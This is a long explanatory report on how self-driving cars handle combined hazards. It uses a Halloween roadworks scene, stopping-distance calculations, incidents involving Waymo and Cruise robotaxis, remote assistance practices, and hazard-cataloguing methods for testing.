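Crossing the centre line may become the right choice after a while, particularly if the worker waves the car through, but the car must be able to see far along the oncoming lane. If it has to spend 30 metres in that lane at 10 mph, it will be there for 6.7 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 35 mph covers 105 metres. If the barrier makes the detour longer, the required viewing distance grows in proportion. Entering the closed lane is acceptable only if the worker clearly directs the car into it.

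Waiting disrupts traffic more in some places than in others. Tech Brew (2025) described a ride in a driverless May Mobility van that stopped behind a garbage truck in a parking lot. The truck had not started collecting, and a human driver might have gone around it, but the van waited until the truck had finished and moved. Ed Olson, the company's chief executive, said that the van might not have done the perfect thing but "did a safe thing". The delay mattered little in a parking lot, but the same wait in the only open lane of a city street would hold up everyone behind.

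### How fast the vehicle can safely approach

Whether the car can stop in time depends on its speed when it detects the hazard. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay between detection and braking, and a is the deceleration. Assume t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. From 35 mph (15.6 m/s) the car travels 7.8 metres before it brakes and 20.4 metres while braking, about 28 metres in all. From 25 mph it needs about 16 metres, and from 15 mph about 7.

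The planner needs the reverse calculation, from the distance at which it can detect something to the highest speed from which it can stop. Solving the equation for v gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

If the car can detect the child in black only at 18 metres, the highest safe speed is −3 + √(9 + 216) = 12 m/s, or 27 mph. Wet leaves are common at the end of October. If they cut braking to 4 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to about 10.2 m/s, or 23 mph.

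The table applies the formula to other hazards in the scene. The 40 metres for the ladder is the night-time distance assumed in the first section. The 8 metres for a child stepping out from behind the barrier is also an assumption.

| Hazard | Detection distance | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 40 m | 43 mph | 36 mph |
| Child in black | 18 m | 27 mph | 23 mph |
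| Child stepping out from behind the barrier | 8 m | 16 mph | 14 mph |

A car that considered only the ladder could drive at the 35 mph limit, even on wet leaves. The children require a much lower speed, and the hidden child, whom no sensor has detected, requires the lowest. The planner therefore has to set the car's speed partly by what could be behind the barrier.

When a car can only just stop in time, a small increase in speed can cause a serious collision. With the child at 18 metres on a dry road, a car doing 27 mph stops just in time. One doing 30 mph hits the child at about 15 mph, and one doing 35 mph hits the child at about 25 mph. The formula assumes that the child is standing in the car's path and leaves no safety margin, so a careful planner would keep the car below 27 mph.

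Slowing early helps with nearly every hazard, including those the car has not yet identified. It shortens the stopping distance, gives the sensors more readings of each object, and gives people more time to get out of the way. Covering 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 35 mph adds only about 8.5 seconds.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts published in March by the US National Transportation Safety Board (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large sport utility vehicle. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in daylight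 on a dry road. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction made the collision much less severe.

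The dispute is about how the car drove before the child appeared. Waymo's model of an attentive driver, called NIEON, starts from the speed and position of the car under test and replaces only the reaction, so it cannot show whether a human would have been driving more slowly. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* compares the car with a careful driver who adjusts to visible risk, and treats a child emerging from between stopped cars at school drop-off as an ordinary event. Koopman also told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might have taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

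The speed limit gives this argument some force. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that a car doing 15 mph instead of 17 mph, with the same braking over the same distance, would have stopped just short of the girl. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before contact, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car doing 15 mph has to lose only 15² = 225 to stop. The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance ahead, and the published speeds are approximate.

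The car's 17 mph was already well below the limit, and Koopman concedes that outsiders do not know whether it had slowed for the surroundings. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB later placed the girl between two vehicles in a queue, but a driver could expect children to get out of vehicles in either situation.

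A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), could be used to test the disputed part. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June after developing it with researchers at TU Delft. ReD simulates a driver who updates beliefs as a situation develops and then brakes, swerves or does both. Unlike NIEON, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Starting the simulation before the school, with the queue and the other children in view, would give a fairer comparison for Santa Monica. The result would still depend on how much caution the model's designers attribute to a competent driver.

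### When slowing down is not enough

Slowing abruptly can cause a rear-end collision. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap is 23 metres at 35 mph and 10 metres at 15 mph. Braking gently and early gives the following driver more time, so the main dangers are late, hard braking and unexpected stops.

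Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report filed with the regulator, describes such a stop in San Francisco in February 2026. A Waymo car began a left turn on a green light, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic. The car behind moved forward and hit it, causing a minor injury. Another report on Platform Aeronaut describes a collision that month after a Waymo car moved off at a green light and stopped for a pedestrian. Yielding was the right response both times. Two reports are too few to establish how often yielding leads to a crash, but they show that a planner has to account for the traffic behind as well as the hazards ahead.

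A stopped car can also block an ambulance or a fire engine. In the Halloween scene, a car that stops right in front of the ladder, alongside the concrete barrier, leaves no room to pass. Stopping further back, where there are only barrels, would let the car pull aside. Trying not to block other vehicles can also be dangerous. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and moved off too early, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that the system includes features meant to avoid impeding buses.

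Flooded roads are a clearer exception, because a slow car can still float. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek.

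Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a safety defect that it can fix remotely: on faster roads, the vehicles could slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The recall filing does not give a cause. The planner may have weighed the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic and chosen a compromise that suited neither hazard. Driving slowly is often a good response to an uncertain obstacle, but a car has to stop before it reaches deep water.

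The interim remedy did not change how the cars choose a manoeuvre. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, and NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development. A storm in Atlanta in May showed the limits of this approach. Waymo told the AJC that the flooding began before the weather service had sent a flash-flood advisory, though such alerts are only one of its inputs (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

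Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the cars and said it got stuck three times. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Later, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although that lane had more water and cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily. Waymo said only one car in the city needed recovery and a handful of others were temporarily held up. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods that no weather forecast would predict, such as those caused by a burst water main.

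### Losing sight of an officer

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. It stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the recall filing.

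Vietnam's Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the system did not adequately retain an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). Waymo linked only this collision to the fault. Recall 26E087 covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

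The car had detected the officer and understood the signal, so better recognition would not have prevented the crash. A planner that chooses a new manoeuvre several times a second needs a stored record of the signal, or it will lose the signal when a truck passes in front of the officer. It also needs a rule for deleting that record. A new signal from the officer should replace the old one, but if the officer leaves while hidden, a car that never deletes the record will wait indefinitely. If the car deletes the record after a fixed time, it will again lose the signal whenever the view stays blocked for longer.

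Both the officer and the other vehicle were hidden in this crash. An intersection can look clear because it is empty or because something is blocking the view, and the right response differs. The Halloween scene could also hide both the person directing traffic and another road user. If the worker shows a stop sign and then steps behind a truck, the car should stay stopped even if the lane ahead looks free. It should also allow for a child or another vehicle behind the truck.

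### Rules, simulation and reasoning in language

Engineers could handle these cases by writing more rules. A rule to remain stopped until the officer gives a new signal is short, quick to run and easy to test. But the twenty conditions from the first section form 190 pairs, and each pair may need its own exception. May Mobility's *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) calls this approach "early commitment", because engineers fix the response before the car meets the situation. The white paper uses the same term for neural networks trained to respond to situations, whose responses are also fixed in advance. It acknowledges that early commitment works well in common situations, such as stopping at a red light.

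May Mobility instead simulates the options while driving, using a method called multi-policy decision making (MPDM). A policy here is a general behaviour, such as following the car ahead, going a little slower or shifting slightly to the left. The software lists plausible actions for every nearby road user, including unlikely but dangerous ones. It then selects 6 to 12 policies for the car and simulates hundreds of futures, each with a different set of actions by the other road users. It rejects any policy that leads to a collision or close call in any plausible future. It then picks the remaining policy that makes the most comfortable progress, and repeats the process five times a second.

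This suits compound cases because engineers don't have to anticipate each combination of hazards. In the Halloween scene, the software would simulate the ladder, the barrier, the worker and the children together. Passing through the closed lane would fail if the worker steps back in even one simulated future. If the car cannot tell whether a child will cross or stay at the kerb, the policy has to be safe in both cases, which usually means going slower.

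The method descends from *MPDM*, research at the University of Michigan by Cunningham, Galceran, Olson and colleagues. Their software scored each simulated policy and picked the one with the highest score, without rejecting policies for a single bad future. It assumed that other drivers mostly follow the rules, and it simulated only the most likely behaviour of each. It chose a policy roughly once a second, which was too slow for emergency vehicles or abrupt changes, so Cunningham and colleagues designed every policy to give a safe action without waiting for the next choice.

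Computers have become faster since then, but the number of possible futures is still a problem. May Mobility now says its software evaluates about 1,000 of them every second. If it still decides five times a second and compares 6 to 12 policies, each policy gets about 17 to 33 futures per decision. If the worker, the dog and two children can each do three things, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so the software has to select the ones that matter and could leave out the one that happens.

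*EPSILON* (2021), another planner of this type, simplifies further. It estimates each road user's intention at the start of a simulation and keeps it fixed throughout, because updating it at every step would make the computation grow exponentially. This assumption fails when a child starts to cross and then runs back to a friend. *EPSILON* also represents another road user's intention as a choice among lane centre lines, which works for cars but would describe a loose dog's movements poorly.

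*MARC* (2023) uses contingency planning, in which the car has one plan for the next moment and several possible continuations. The paper criticises planners that choose one best policy for all the simulated futures and produce a single path for it. In the Halloween scene, the car could slow down for two seconds, then stop if a child moves into the lane or continue if the child waits. Slowing early makes both continuations possible, so the car doesn't have to choose between them too soon.

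Rejecting every policy with a plausible collision is also difficult because the result depends heavily on what counts as plausible. A child standing at the kerb could always run out. If the software counts that as plausible at every moment, every policy may fail the test and the car may never pass. May Mobility limits plausible actions to those that are physically possible and consistent with the past few seconds of movement, but a child who has stood still for several seconds can still run. The simulation will also omit a child whom the sensors have missed, unless the software deliberately adds hidden people. The white paper makes a good case for the design but reports no crash rates or comparative tests.

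Another approach uses a driving model that reasons in language. From camera images, the model generates a short description of what matters in the scene and what the car should do, and then a path. In the Halloween scene, the description might include that the ladder blocks the lane, that the worker may be about to move it, and that the car should therefore stop well back. General knowledge of ladders and workers could help with a combination missing from the driving data. Datasets such as *WorkDrive*, which includes written reasons for decisions in work zones, could supply training examples.

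Developers have moved in this direction since 2025. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo uses both fast-thinking and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a suite of driving models, simulation tools and datasets that includes a model of this kind. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility told Tech Brew that end-to-end models give vehicles more reasoning and flexibility in situations they have never met. These accounts describe designs and expectations, which are weaker evidence than a measured drop in mistakes on unfamiliar combinations.

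One objection to having the model write out its reasoning is the delay. If this took a full second, a car at 25 mph would travel another 11 metres before it responded, and its stopping distance would grow from 16 metres to 27, too far to stop for a child detected at 18 metres. Splitting the work between a fast system and a slow one avoids this if the fast system can brake without waiting for the slow one. The slow system can then handle less urgent questions, such as whether to go around the ladder after stopping.

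A written explanation may also differ from what determined the path. A model could generate text describing a yield to the worker while its path passes too close to them, or a convincing reason based on an object that is not there. Engineers can compare the text with the path, which most learned policies do not allow, but the path can be unsafe even when the explanation is correct.

The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A language model could predict that the worker is probably about to clear the lane, a simulator could test the available paths against what the worker and children might do, and a few hard constraints could rule out any path that passes too close to a person. This last check has to run faster than the other two methods and should not be subject to the same perception errors. If it rejects every path past the ladder, the car should stay where it is and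 ask a human for help.

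## Stopping safely and calling for remote help

A car that finds no acceptable path past the ladder has to stop, get advice, and then either drive on or wait for someone to collect it. Seven operators, including the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026), described how they handle this in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Markey had asked how much their vehicles rely on remote staff.

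### From doubt to an answer

Signs of uncertainty in the software include the planner rejecting every path, the perception software repeatedly switching an object between two labels, and the car standing still for longer than a set limit. Anomaly scores could also trigger a request, but at the false-alarm rates measured so far, they would trigger requests even on empty streets. The car slows down during this uncertainty, which often disappears as the car gets closer or as people move. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human answers.

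If the doubt remains, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Despite the name, SAE requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash, not that the risk be minimal in any objective sense (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years trying to add a minimum standard to the term. He argues that a car may not deserve SAE's level 4, the class for vehicles that need no human to take over, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

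The car then sends its camera views to a remote worker, along with a question or a proposed plan. At the robotaxi company Motional, the worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The ADS checks the worker's answer against its current sensor data and can delay acting on it or reject it. In one example from Waymo, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route.

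If remote help does not respond, Aurora's trucks are meant to pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars are meant to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If remote help does not solve the problem, the company sends staff or a tow truck.

### No kerb to pull over to

A robotaxi would normally pull over to the kerb. In the Halloween scene, barrels fill the kerb lane, and the pavements before and after the closure are full of children, who may step off the kerb where the car would stop.

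The car may also find out too late that it needs to stop. If the barrels begin 60 metres before the ladder and the sensors detect the ladder at 40 metres, the car has already driven 20 metres past the last open stretch of kerb. Reversing in the dark among children would be worse than staying put. Stopping gently from 25 mph takes about 37 metres if the car brakes at 2 m/s² after a half-second delay. To stop before the first barrel, it would therefore have to decide 97 metres from the ladder, knowing only that there are children around a lane closure ahead. The car could be cautious and stop to ask for help at every crowded closure, but most closures have no ladder, and each request takes up a remote worker's time.

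The best place left to stop is probably in the open lane, well short of the ladder and beside the barrels, with the hazard lights on. A human driver would stop there too, so the stop passes Smith's test at first. But after a minute or so, the human would get out and move the ladder or speak to the worker, while the empty car would still be blocking the lane.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

Leaving the lane can be more dangerous than blocking it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road while pulling over. Koopman reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The published report of that investigation is heavily redacted in places, and he advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

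The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. While she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

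About two seconds later, the impact had carried her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car. The car could have avoided her by braking immediately, but the software was no longer tracking her reliably. It sent its first braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified object. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It then stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel, without recognising that a person was trapped, and might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.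 Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the remote staff did.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare" edge case. Pulling out of traffic might have been reasonable after a real side impact, but here it caused harm because of what had happened in the previous few seconds. Koopman concludes that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He thinks a brief wait for remote staff is worth blocking a lane, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise's designers to favor clearing the lane instead.

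In the Halloween scene, this rule would keep the car still after any bump until the software or a human had accounted for every child it had recently tracked. A wheel hitting the ladder might produce similar sensor readings, so the car would sometimes wait unnecessarily.

After the Santa Monica collision in January 2026, the Waymo car stayed in its lane. The NTSB reported that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This response is close to what Koopman recommends. But less than a month later, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a human has confirmed it. Waymo did not explain how a car would first check that nobody is underneath.

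### What the operators disclosed

Operators distinguish remote assistance, in which a human answers questions or suggests a path, from remote driving, in which a human steers and brakes over a network link. The table combines the operators' letters with figures that some of them later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, excluding the time a human needs to think.

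| Operator | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Location of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a plan | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
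| Waymo | Advise, and prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla described remote driving as a backup for rare cases when every other option has failed.

The companies argue that these workers advise and do not drive. Waymo's agents each answer one request, on average within "a matter of seconds", and then return to a shared pool; they do not watch cars continuously. The ADS remains responsible for braking and avoiding collisions while it waits, so a slow answer should cause a delay and not a crash. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance.

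Having the car stop before it asks for advice is a good answer to worries about network delay. At 25 mph, a car travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it remotely. Someone advising a car stopped in front of a ladder needs far longer than that to understand the scene, so the delay hardly matters. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

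All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, but Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 or so. If each agent helps one car at a time, at most about 2% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles, a category that would include a ladder, fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

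### Koopman's four requirements

Koopman considers remote assistance necessary for robotaxis and rejects the idea that it is optional advice. He argues that safety requires the car to detect when it needs help, the human to understand the scene and have the time and authority to resolve it, and dangerous human mistakes to be rare.

Deciding when to request help is difficult because machine-learning models tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. In the Halloween scene, the car would probably request help with the ladder, since it blocks the lane. But if the software confidently labels the worker's sign as a permanent stop sign, the car will stop, find the way clear and drive on without requesting help. The car also wouldn't request help if it confidently misidentified the dinosaur costume.

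A remote worker who connects after the car has stopped sees the street as it is now. If a child walked behind the barrier ten seconds earlier, the live view may show only concrete, so the worker also needs a replay that covers the right period. The first clip the Cruise car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Darkness may also prevent the worker from seeing the child in black in the camera images, even if the lidar has detected the child.

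Koopman estimates that a human may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. Waymo's average of a few seconds includes simple requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, so it is a poor guide to how long an agent would need for a street like this one. By the time an answer arrives, the worker may have picked up the ladder or a child may have moved into the suggested path. That is a good reason to let the ADS refuse advice, but refusals can also leave a car stuck. *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*, from Attack of the Fanboy, describes a passenger's video from Atlanta in which a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road and a company representative said the car was "not taking my suggestion". The account comes from one passenger, and the outlet could not verify Waymo's side. In the Halloween scene, an agent could suggest crossing the centre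 line, but if the ADS refused, someone would have to go there and move the ladder.

A remote agent's mistake can lead a car to drive on after it has correctly stopped. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. It drove past the bus, which was picking up pupils, only after an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No". Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to robotaxis.

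Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more plausible when the car's sensors supply evidence against the advice, as when an agent suggests a path through a cyclist. If the car requests help because its software cannot interpret a signal, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. In the Halloween scene, the car could reject a path that runs too close to the worker, but it would have to rely on the agent's reply about whether the worker is waving it through.

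Two agents looking at the same dark images would tend to make the same mistakes, so asking both would help less than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two agents who each answered 1% of such questions wrongly would both be wrong only once in 10,000 questions. Asking both would also double the workload, which matters most when many cars need help at once.

### The power outage of December 2025

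On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

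City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a similar figure for the number of robotaxis, probably a misreading, since one car can stop many times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

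A rough model shows how such a backlog forms. Assume that 600 cars share 50 agents and that each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, so the agents can give 100 answers a minute. On an ordinary evening, if each car requests help once an hour, there are 10 requests a minute and about five agents are busy. During the outage, assume that each car reaches a dark signal after every 4 minutes of driving and always requests help. The agents can then answer each car only once every 6 minutes (600 ÷ 100), so it waits at a signal for 2 of those minutes. If answers take a minute because the streets are more confusing, each car gets one every 12 minutes and waits for 8, so doubling the handling time quadruples the delay. Waymo's cars requested help only some of the time, so the real numbers would differ.

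Smith suspected that the way a company sorts and assigns requests could make delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free the car at the front before answering those behind it. He also said the cars might have been rejecting the advice they received. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, though having the cars request help at dark signals was a design decision.

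Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request remote help at dark signals. This eliminates many requests without more agents, but it also removes a human check and works only for causes the company has planned for. Halloween could produce a different kind of surge, because children in costume are out all over a city at the same hour. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, although its letter to Markey two weeks earlier had given company-wide totals for both.

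### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

After the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck among crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that about a dozen were affected, while KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported more than 30 in one parking area. Some sat in traffic so long that their batteries ran out, and roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove them.

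During the outage, most cars had room to move but were waiting for an answer from remote staff. On 4 July, even an instant answer would have done little to help a car that was boxed in. If a stopped car's battery goes flat, a crew also has to reach it through the same traffic, so a stop that is safe for ten minutes can become a serious obstruction after three hours.

The robotaxis were not the only cause. Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026), an opinion piece, blames the lack of good public transport. A plan for dedicated bus lanes on one street had fallen through, and an emergency blocked an express bus lane on another for part of the evening, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam. But Lurie wrote to the state that stalled autonomous vehicles had blocked key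 streets and brought traffic to a standstill.

New state rules on emergencies had taken effect three days earlier. Local officials can now order robotaxis out of an area, and the company has to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of an order, according to Automotive Fleet. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a car trapped in gridlock could receive it on time and still be unable to move. The rules also set training standards for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. These reports should show how often cars get stuck.

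Lurie wants companies to prove that they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy cars at major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events, including World Cup matches. After the outage, Koopman had called for proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block roads and cut the mobile network at the same time, so thousands of cars would need remote help more often than usual but be unable to request it.

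## Listing the conditions and choosing which combinations to test

Most of the failures described so far were discovered on public roads. To find such failures earlier, an assessor has to list the conditions a vehicle could meet and choose which to test together. The list is never complete, and even a short one gives far more combinations than anyone can test with a real car.

### Scene layers and ODD vocabularies

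An assessor who lists conditions from memory can easily forget a whole category. Layered scene models reduce that risk by sorting everything around the car into a fixed set of layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses the six layers of the PEGASUS research project. The table sorts the Halloween scene into the same layers.

| Layer | Halloween scene |
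|---|---|
| 1. Road geometry | Lanes, kerb, pavement |
| 2. Road furniture and rules | Lane markings, 35 mph limit |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Barrels, concrete barrier, closed pavement |
| 4. Moving objects | Worker, children, dog, other cars, ladder |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Darkness, wet leaves |
| 6. Digital information | Outdated map, link to remote staff |

The ladder is hard to classify because it is neither moving nor part of the roadworks. It is in layer 4 here because someone could move it. Layer 6 is useful because few people looking at a photograph of the street would think to list an outdated map.

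The layers describe the street but not what the car has to do there. Shinde and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics therefore combine them with a list of 21 driving behaviours. In their worked example, a truck changes lanes on a three-lane highway on a rainy night while another vehicle cuts in, 1.5 seconds from a collision. Rain and darkness also increase the gap the truck must leave by 20%, a figure used for illustration.

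An assessor then has to turn such descriptions into tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a ladder in the lane at night". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a ladder 20 to 80 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a ladder 40 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph.

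ODD vocabularies give assessors agreed names for the conditions. The standards bodies BSI, ISO and ASAM have each published one. Czarnecki considers them a useful start but far too coarse for finding hazards, and adds categories such as social events. Halloween, for example, changes how many children are out, what they wear and where they walk, all at once.

### Guidewords and the GOBI catalogue

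A vocabulary of this kind mostly names ordinary things, such as cargo, a manhole or a traffic light. Czarnecki's method, GOBI, turns them into hazards by combining them with guidewords, as in "unsecured cargo", "malfunctioning traffic lights" and "exploding manhole". GOBI applies nearly 100 guidewords to the world outside the vehicle, whereas an older method called HAZOP applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "late" to the design of a system.

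In the Halloween scene, an assessor who combined "obstructed" with "pavement" would think of children walking in the road. Combining "unclear" with "worker" would suggest a hand signal that the car could misread. The assessor discards combinations that make no sense, analyses the risk of the others, and searches the internet for recordings of each. Those recordings often show further hazards, which the assessor adds to the list.

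The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first pass, which used guidewords and suggestions from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other 250 or so came from looking at recordings. This is good evidence that experts miss many conditions when they don't look at recordings, even if they use a systematic method and a language model.

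Some hazards that sound exotic are common in certain places. New York's fire department responded to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, about one a day.

The catalogue covers much of the Halloween scene, including lost cargo, costumed pedestrians, children dashing into the road and unclear signals from people directing traffic. It lists large and exotic animals but not a small loose dog. It also omits ordinary darkness, because annotators record the light, weather and road surface of each video separately. An assessor who combined only the 347 listed hazards would therefore miss every combination that includes an ordinary night.

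The number of conditions counted in a scene depends on how fine-grained the labels are. In one dashcam video from Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts, dust fills the air and the truck crosses into oncoming traffic, all in under four seconds. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions, but two of them, "vehicle losing control" and "uncontrolled moving vehicle", start and end at the same moments and describe much the same thing.

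Czarnecki acknowledges that the list is open-ended, that a single camera shows only part of a scene, and that most of the recordings show human drivers. People also share some events far more than others, so the number of videos is a poor guide to how often a hazard occurs. For example, videos of people riding on the outside of cars are easy to find, but videos of an earthquake filmed while crossing a bridge are very rare.

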